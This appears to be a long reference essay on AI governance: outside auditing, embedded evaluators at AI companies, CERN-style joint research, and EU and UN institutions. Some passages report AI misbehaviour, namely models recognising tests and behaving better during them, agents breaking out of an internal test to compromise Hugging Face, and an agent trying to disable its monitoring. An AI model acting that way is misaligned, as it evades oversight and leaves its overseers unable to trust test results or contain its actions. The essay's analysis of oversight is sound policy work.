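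Approval depends on a regulator that can refuse it. Existing agencies are not fully independent of the industries they regulate. Industry fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs, and the FAA relies on Boeing's staff for some certification work. But both agencies can legally keep a product off the market. Most outside testers of frontier AI can't, and many depend on the developer for access to the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

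### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, but researchers at West Virginia University exposed it in 2014 by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

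An AI model can cause the same problem without anyone intending to cheat, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. If a model detected nine out of ten tests and always behaved well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs would be evidence about its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, or a million failures a day. If it detected every test, the clean runs would provide almost no evidence about its normal behaviour.

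Tests before release may also come too late. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before deployment, but its own staff and AI agents may use a model long before the public does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have prevented this, because it happened much earlier in development. In January 2025 METR had already called pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

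Aircraft and drugs are mostly kept out of wide use until they are approved, since prototypes fly with test pilots and unapproved drugs go only to trial participants. An AI developer can use an unreleased model throughout the company, so outsiders have to start checking models before they reach the market.

### Resident examiners for banks and AI companies

Bank regulators already work this way. Examiners have inspected American national banks since the 1860s, and a team of officials now works year-round at the largest ones. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They usually keep their findings confidential, but their agencies can fine a bank, remove its managers or order it to change its practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators also inspect nuclear plants, meat producers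 and drug factories on site.

AI companies began to try something similar in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

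In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators permanent, employee-like access, citing bank supervisors as the precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six of them and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners.

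OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
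- Staff from Transluce, another evaluator, are spending six weeks on site to check how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements differ from bank supervision in important ways.

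| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | The law | The company | The company |
| Access | All of the bank's affairs | Similar to an employee's | Whatever each agreed project needs |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through their agencies | None | None |
| Publication | Findings mostly confidential | Public reports, with redactions | Public reports, with redactions and possible delays |

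*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few people and, as METR itself discloses, close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last point weakens the comparison with banks the most, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

METR's main power is therefore to publish, and Anthropic has already limited that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. The public learns less from a bank examination, but secrecy does less harm in banking because the examiner's agency can act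 on what it finds.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but concludes they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

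Legal powers would not be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to share its outlook. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. METR's six evaluators could face the same pressure, particularly if they want to keep their access.

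Even so, the embedded evaluators are an improvement on tests of a finished model. They can examine training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began, and the weaknesses found in March are evidence that outsiders notice things employees miss. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter and a formal way to raise serious concerns with the company's board. They would eventually add a government body for cases where the board does nothing. Brundage and colleagues expect less for now, because they consider the top two of their four levels of assurance technically out of reach. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

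### What a developer could have to show

For a closed general-purpose model, the evidence favours continuing supervision over a single decision before release. A regulator could still require some safeguards in advance, such as tests for abilities that might cause mass casualties and proof that the developer can detect misuse and withdraw the model. It could then let the developer expand access in stages. This approach would combine the phases of drug trials with the defect reports used in aviation, and would not require the regulator to certify every use of a model, which no one can do.

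Open-weight models need more evidence before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. The case for drug-style approval is strongest for open-weight models near the frontier, although the regulator would have to assume that users will remove their safeguards. An approval rule would also be easy to avoid if a developer in another country could publish a similar model without approval.

Allowing market entry without prior approval is still the sensible default for small models and most products built on larger ones. Thierer's worry about barriers to newcomers is justified in these cases, since a start-up can't pay for hundreds of millions of test runs. If a company sells a model for a defined medical purpose, such as diagnosing cancer, the existing medical regulator can ask for a trial with a proper endpoint.

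All of these options depend on incident reports. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Williams and Scurrell, who think the true numbers are much higher. Nobody can tell from these counts whether AI became more or less safe per use without knowing how many people used it each year. NASA's confidential reporting system would be a good model for near misses, such as an agent that tried to disable its monitoring and failed. Companies have little reason to report these voluntarily if they expect a lawsuit, so a reporting law would need to offer some protection without excusing actual harm.

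### US and EU rules in late 2026

In the European Union, developers have legal duties but don't need permission to release a model. The AI Act, which Hatz traces partly to product-safety law, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, but its role is closer to supervision than to the FDA's veto over new drugs.

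US federal law does not require approval before an AI model is released. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let the government review its models first, under an executive order that made such reviews voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

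State laws go further on some points. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the same deadline the FDA sets for drug companies to report serious and unexpected side effects. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Neither state requires approval before release.

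Where testing is voluntary, a company can also stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, but in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests. According to Ticong, the company had paused some outside hacking tests while it reviewed how Claude models came to affect real systems. That may have been a good reason, but the institute had no legal power to require the tests.

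## CERN and other joint projects as models for shared AI research

Governments would depend less on AI companies' permission if they ran their own advanced research, and they usually cite CERN as the precedent. In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. Demis Hassabis described a more ambitious idea at Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as favouring a pause in building bigger models if all the big AI companies joined in, and as saying he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AI neared human-level general intelligence.

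People keep proposing a "CERN for AI", according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, but they mean very different things by it:

- A shared computing facility would let academics run experiments that their universities can't afford.
- An international safety laboratory would study how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues imagined is of this kind.
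- A joint developer would train frontier models on behalf of its member states.

### How CERN works

After the Second World War, many European physicists left for the United States, which had the best accelerators. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, but Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* gives most of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did the organising.

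Twelve countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. It requires the laboratory to do basic research, stay out of military work, and publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the budget, but each country has one vote on the governing council. By 2025 CERN had 25 members, which together paid about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year.

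CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while universities and institutes around the world build most of the detectors and send people to work on them. A staff of fewer than 3,000 supports more than 12,000 visiting researchers. The work is slow. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine started up in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

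This arrangement suited particle physics unusually well. No member could afford the machines alone, and no company wanted to build them. The results had so little commercial or military use that members lost nothing by publishing them. CERN's most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product, and the laboratory made it free to use in 1993. The equipment also lasts for decades. The accelerator that CERN finished in 1959 still feeds particles into the Large Hadron Collider.

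### What the AI versions keep and lose

The coding below is this reference's own.

| Condition that helped CERN | Shared computing facility | Safety laboratory | Joint developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment too expensive for one member | Kept, for universities | Partly kept | Kept for most countries, lost for the United States and China |
| Results safe to publish | Mostly kept | Partly kept | Lost |
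| No military work | Kept, if someone checks what users do | Partly kept | Probably lost |
| Little direct commercial value | Partly kept | Mostly kept | Lost |
| No private rivals for staff | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Equipment useful for decades | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A shared computing facility is the form of shared AI research most like CERN. Its members would have to keep paying for new equipment, though, since AI chips go out of date within a few years. The facility could also be spread across several sites, because researchers can use a data centre from anywhere, whereas physicists had to travel to the accelerator.

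The joint developer would have little in common with CERN. Its models would be very valuable to companies and armed forces, and it would have to compete for staff with private firms. *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a Brussels think tank in 2024, says these firms offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. The paper's own plan includes work on cyber defence and intelligence gathering, which may be sensible for Europe but is hard to reconcile with CERN's ban on military work.

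### The Manhattan Project, INTELSAT, ITER and the Space Station

People who want a joint developer could choose from several other precedents.

| Project | Members | Cost | Timeline | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States, with British and Canadian help | About $2 billion, or over $30 billion at today's prices | 1942 to the first bomb in 1945 | US Army |
| INTELSAT | 11 countries at first, over 140 by 2001 | $200 million planned at the start | Founded 1964, first satellite 1965, worldwide coverage 1969 | A US company held 61% at first |
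| ITER | The European Union and six countries | About €5 billion planned, now over €20 billion | Agreed 2006; start of operation moved from 2016 to 2034 | Members jointly |
| International Space Station | 15 countries | Over $100 billion | US plan announced 1984, first module 1998, assembly finished 2011 | NASA leads; partners own their modules |

**The Manhattan Project** was fast because one government set the goal, paid whatever it cost and put a single general in charge. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission mainly links government supercomputers and scientific data, so it is closer to a shared computing facility.

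The Manhattan Project is a poor model for stopping work once the reason for racing has gone. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Soviet spies also obtained the design despite the project's secrecy. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology that Britain had helped to develop, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. A similar AI project would also start from a different position, because private companies already have the expertise that the army had to assemble.

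**INTELSAT** ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the rockets and most of the know-how, and could have built a purely American network, but it invited other countries to invest in a joint one. Comsat, an American company, managed the organisation and could outvote the other members. Members bought shares according to their use of the system, so the American share fell as others' use grew. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40% of the votes on the board.

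Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed INTELSAT as a model for governing AGI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), partly because advanced AI, like satellite communication, will probably have mainly commercial uses. INTELSAT also let members place calls through its satellites without learning to build the rockets, much as customers can use a closed AI model without getting its weights.

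But the United States needed partners, because international phone calls need a connection at both ends. A country can use a frontier model without sharing it, so allies would have to offer something else, and a few can. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, for example, are essential for making the most advanced chips. American restrictions also helped persuade Europe to develop its own Ariane rocket. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch a French and German satellite only if it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT.

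**ITER**, a fusion reactor under construction in France, spreads its costs by having members supply parts instead of money. Each member can then spend most of its contribution at home, but parts made on different continents have to fit together. In 2022 the project reported that sections of the reactor vessel were the wrong shape at the joints and that cooling pipes had cracked. It now expects to start operating 18 years later than it planned in 2006.

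A joint AI project could buy finished chips, so it wouldn't have this exact problem, but it could easily have a related one because every member would like a data centre. Juijn and colleagues warn that spreading the chips across all the member countries would waste a lot of money, because chips exchange data constantly during a large training run. They recommend one to five campuses, with the researchers together in one place.

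**The International Space Station** was also slow and expensive, but it was built. The United States brought in Russia in 1993 partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere, and the partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States kept China out, and China built its own station. If a joint frontier AI project excluded China, China would probably build its own again, this time without having to start from scratch.

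### Taking safety researchers out of the companies

A safety laboratory would have its own computing power and engineers, and agreements giving it access to developers' models. Ho and colleagues argue that safety research is a public good that companies may underfund, and that a prestigious project could attract scientists who wouldn't otherwise work on safety. Governments would not have to run the laboratory. Ho and colleagues expect countries and companies already worried about the risks to start it, with broad membership later so that others would trust the findings.

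One of their two doubts was that the project would pull safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Researchers may learn more when they work close to development, and a company that loses its safety staff could become more dangerous. Joint appointments or advisory roles might help. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that leading companies might do less safety research of their own if an international project were doing it for them.

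The other was access, which companies would be reluctant to grant because someone with deep access to a model could copy its weights or work out how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest matching access to the task. Researchers can develop many safety tests through the same interface that customers use. Those who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model.

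Access to weights is less of an obstacle in 2026 than it was when they wrote. Open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier, so a public laboratory could study a very capable one without permission. It would still learn little about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. For that, embedding outside evaluators in the companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, looks more promising than moving company researchers to a public laboratory. The laboratory could also develop tests and equipment for the embedded evaluators to use.

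*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the whole approach because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. It argues that a modest CERN for AI would do little for safety, and that the version that would do a lot is probably unrealistic because it would require a pause and a merger of all the companies. It recommends that states first agree on red lines and then create a body to verify them.

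This is a good argument against a joint developer that enters the race. It is less convincing against a safety laboratory, because enforcement needs research too. Baker and colleagues found that much of the equipment for verifying a treaty doesn't work well enough yet, and a joint laboratory would be a natural place to develop it.

### European plans at the end of 2026

Europe has the most developed plans, and they differ greatly in size.

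| Plan | What it would provide | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Grants, and access to computing, models and data | €107 million in core grants | Pilot phase since November 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | Seven very large data centres, built by companies | €10 billion of EU funding; the Commission hopes for €20 billion more from investors | Open for bids since July 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | An open, non-profit research laboratory | Over €1 billion to start | Launched on 2 December 2026 |
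| "CERN for AI", as proposed by Juijn and colleagues | A joint developer of frontier models | €30–35 billion over three years | Proposal only |

The Commission presents RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as its answer to von der Leyen's promise. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes it as a "virtual institute" that links existing centres, so it has no single site. At the end of August 2026 it was still recruiting its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind pledged support in October. Such support can include models, computing or training. The plan to develop RAISE further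 falls under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

Some researchers think RAISE should not be called a CERN for AI. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for one pan-European centre that brings people and equipment together, and warn against diluting the CERN model. They are right that a set of grants isn't a laboratory, but a distributed network may work just as well for biologists or historians who need computing time.

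The gigafactories are more for industry than for science. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and that together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI centres.

EFAI comes closest to a laboratory like CERN. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with the European Commission to do research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing for universities. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners are to contribute €800 million over five years, and the member countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

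A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of one gigafactory. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the yearly total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. EFAI could train one model slightly above the often-proposed 10²⁶ threshold if it used the whole year's computing on it. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year. Adding the private money brings the total to about €360 million, around a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues think a competitive developer needs. EFAI's founders seem to know this, since they want new kinds of AI beyond today's large language models. That is a reasonable bet for a small laboratory, but the result may be very different from a European OpenAI.

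A full joint developer still has no sponsor. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who supports the idea, blames the lack of a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and governments. The most detailed European attempt is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, which also produced the 2024 proposal. It would give control to the member countries, at first European states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with two expert boards to advise them. It would avoid the need for a new treaty by adopting a legal form that the EU already uses for joint research ventures. The plan answers many of the questions about governance but not how to fund the project.

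### Openness against security

CERN can publish everything because nobody can do much harm with its findings about particle physics. A joint AI developer that published everything would be releasing the weights of frontier models, and could not recall them. Supporters have proposed two ways to address this problem.

One option is to give up openness. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be a single, highly secure laboratory, and its members would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. If it worked, this would end the race as well as the leaks. But members would need to detect secret projects elsewhere, so the plan depends on the same verification as an arms control treaty. It has more in common with the Baruch Plan than with CERN, and it would require the United States to hand over its lead, which it was reluctant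 to do with nuclear weapons in 1946.

The other is to divide the laboratory into tiers. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research in an open lower tier. Models above a set level of risk and sensitive defensive work would go into an upper tier, and governments would have to meet strict security standards to get access to it. *Building CERN for AI* similarly proposes tiers of membership, so that more countries could join later without getting everything.

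The tiers have to be secure against spies. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level security scale from RAND and put the upper tier at levels 3 to 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best-resourced intelligence agencies. Only level 5 might stop such an agency's top-priority operations, and a laboratory with one of the world's best models would surely be a top priority. They accept that level 5 may be needed later, but a developer that planned to catch up with the frontier would need it about as soon as it caught up.

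Researchers would also have to know in advance which tier a project belongs in. Like Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the open tier could become good at hacking without anyone intending it. By then, dozens of visiting scientists might already have worked with it. The laboratory would have to test models repeatedly during training and be willing to shut scientists out of their own project, which CERN has never had to do to its physicists.

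A tiered laboratory is therefore much easier to run if it stays away from the frontier. Most academic computing could remain open, and a safety laboratory could publish its methods but withhold a few results, such as working attacks. EFAI has promised open science, and with its present budget it can probably keep that promise. If one of its speculative long-term projects produces a very capable system, its members will have to decide whether to publish it, and they would do better to agree on the rule before the laboratory opens in 2027.

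## Which precedents shaped the institutions built from 2023 to 2025

Politicians often cite a precedent that has little effect on what officials then build, as von der Leyen did with CERN before the Commission set up RAISE. Identifying the precedents that mattered requires comparing the speeches with the institutions' founding documents and design.

### A test for influence

Evidence that a precedent influenced an institution can be sorted into three grades:

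- Named: the founders cited the precedent as a model in a founding document, such as a treaty, law, resolution or official proposal.
- Copied: they did not cite it there, but gave the institution a distinctive feature of the precedent.
- Speeches only: politicians or advocates mentioned the precedent, but it left no trace in the documents or the design.

A feature is distinctive if officials would probably not have chosen it without knowing the precedent. Line-by-line approval of a scientific summary by governments is distinctive because few bodies besides the IPCC use it, while a secretariat is not, because nearly every organisation has one. A precedent named in a founding document may still have had little influence, so it also matters which of its features the founders kept or dropped.

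Instead of following a precedent, officials may have extended the rules and agencies they already had, as states often prefer to do. The usual sign of this is that a new institution takes its staff, budget or legal text from an older one that the same officials already run. An institution can also follow a precedent while extending existing rules, as the EU's AI Act does.

### The AI safety institutes

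In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the UK AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley summit, but he named no precedent for it. He said that only the developers were testing their models and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that his government had announced in April 2023. Ministers said at the time that they had based it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020.

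The British government modelled its AI taskforce on its Vaccine Taskforce. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, had led the Vaccine Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the AI taskforce on similar terms and quickly hired specialists from companies and universities. His team tested products, whereas Bingham's had bought them. The Vaccine Taskforce is one of the clearest cases of a precedent influencing an AI institution, though lists of precedents for AI governance rarely include it.

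Other governments then copied Britain, but mostly through agencies they already had. The United States put its institute inside NIST, its standards agency, and Japan put one inside its information technology agency. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre. In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) listed institutes or offices in six countries and the European Union. That November, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of institutes, which has since run joint tests of models.

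In 2025 the institutes and their international network dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes also narrowed their focus to hacking, weapons and measurement, but they continued testing, and in 2026 British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3.

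### Two scientific panels and the IPCC

Sunak did name a precedent for the second proposal in his speech, an expert panel to report on the state of AI science. He wanted it to "take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" (IPCC). A week later, governments at Bletchley agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report. The founding statement, published as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), does not mention the IPCC. Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, made the comparison again in January 2025 in its notice *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

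The UN's scientific panel has a better-documented link to the IPCC. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts chosen by the secretary-general, recommended such a panel in 2024. It cited the IPCC and the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation as precedents, along with bodies for biodiversity and Antarctic research, but said none suited AI well enough to copy directly.

Governments created the panel in August 2025 through a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution names no precedent, but it calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The drafters very likely based this wording on the IPCC's motto, which the LawAI review quotes as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

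| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers for each volume | A chair chosen by Britain, with about 100 experts | 40 experts serving three-year terms |
| Who selects them | An elected bureau, mostly from government nominees | Mainly the chair; countries nominate an advisory panel | The secretary-general, from an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
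| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None; country representatives advise | None |
| Pace | Five to nine years between full assessments | Roughly yearly | Yearly, with short briefs in between |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
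| Who sets the procedures | All member governments | The chair and the advisory panel | Left open by the resolution |
| Future | Permanent | Britain runs it until countries agree on a long-term home | Governments may reconsider its mandate in 2027 |

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's AI panel both review existing research and leave policy to governments, as the IPCC does. Neither adopted the IPCC's most distinctive feature, government approval. Experts had full discretion over the content of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), although 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to advise them. The UN says its Secretariat gives the panel administrative help but does not review or approve its findings.

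The UN panel's independence resulted partly from a dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have some guiding role and more say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators also could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they passed a vague resolution. They agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

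### What the two panels have published

Governments had promised to deliver the Safety Report before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but only an interim version was ready by then. The full report followed in January 2025, about 15 months after the Bletchley summit, and a second edition came out in February 2026. Britain committed to providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the notice that accompanied the first edition.

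The UN panel started late but worked quickly. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. The United Nations had announced an inaugural annual report for July. On 1 July, the panel instead published a preliminary report on seven subjects, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it.

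In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel distinguished what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

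The brief appeared about two months after the attack, whereas the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years. The brief was faster partly because it was checked less. Briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the panel issued this one as an advance unedited version. That seems reasonable, because governments needed the document while the incident was still fresh.

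Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. This overlap makes contradictory findings less likely, but it also makes the panel a weaker check on the report. The panel's mandate is much broader, so there is still a reason to keep a separate report on the risks of the most advanced models.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the panel to inform this meeting much as the IPCC informs the UN climate conferences. The panel must present its annual report there.

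The Dialogue otherwise has little in common with climate conferences. Climate negotiators meet for about two weeks each year under a treaty and can adopt decisions or draft further agreements. The Dialogue lasts two days at most, and its co-chairs write a summary. The advisory body had asked for two meetings a year, but governments agreed to one.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In September its co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek agreement on priorities for international governance before a UN review in September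 2027, when governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

The advisory body's other proposals have moved more slowly. It wanted a global AI fund based on lessons from CERN and Gavi. At the July meeting, Guterres announced such a fund and a network for training and technical help, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

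### From toy safety to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act draws on the bloc's earlier product law. In the preamble, lawmakers wrote that the rules for high-risk AI should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for regulating products.

This system dates from 1985. Until then, European governments had tried to agree on laws that set out each product's technical details, which could take many years. Under the New Approach, the law stated only the essential safety requirements, and private standards bodies worked out the details. A manufacturer that followed the official standards could presume its product was legal.

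Toys were among the first products covered. The law requires, for example, that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to choke on. Under the standard, any part that fits inside a specified small cylinder is too small. A company that applies the standards can check its own toys, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which allows it to sell them throughout the EU. If the standards don't cover a toy, an independent body has to examine it. Checking a product against the law is called conformity assessment.

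The AI Act treats high-risk systems in much the same way. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It then assesses its own system, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Like a toymaker, a company that sells certain biometric systems needs an outside assessor if it has not fully applied the official standards. AI used as a safety component in a medical device or a lift goes through that product's existing assessment.

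General-purpose models did not fit the product-safety approach, because conformity assessment is a check that a product is safe for its intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. After the success of ChatGPT, lawmakers added a chapter on them, including the duties for models with systemic risks. They left out the CE mark and conformity assessment, but developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply, much as manufacturers use standards. In January 2024, the Commission created the AI Office inside its existing digital department to supervise these rules.

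The EU missed several deadlines. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. The standards for high-risk systems were a bigger problem. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but the standards were far from ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The schedule for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

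### The Council of Europe convention and the G7 code

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, based its AI treaty on its own human rights law. Governments adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and cited the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights in its preamble. They intended the treaty to apply existing human rights to AI rather than create new ones. They promised to respect those rights when public authorities use AI, and to address the risks from private companies in a way each country could choose.

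The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not copy the strongest part of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, a court that can rule against governments. Countries that join the treaty report to a conference of its members, and they may exempt activities that protect national security. The United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, but the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. It did not have enough ratifications by the end of 2025.

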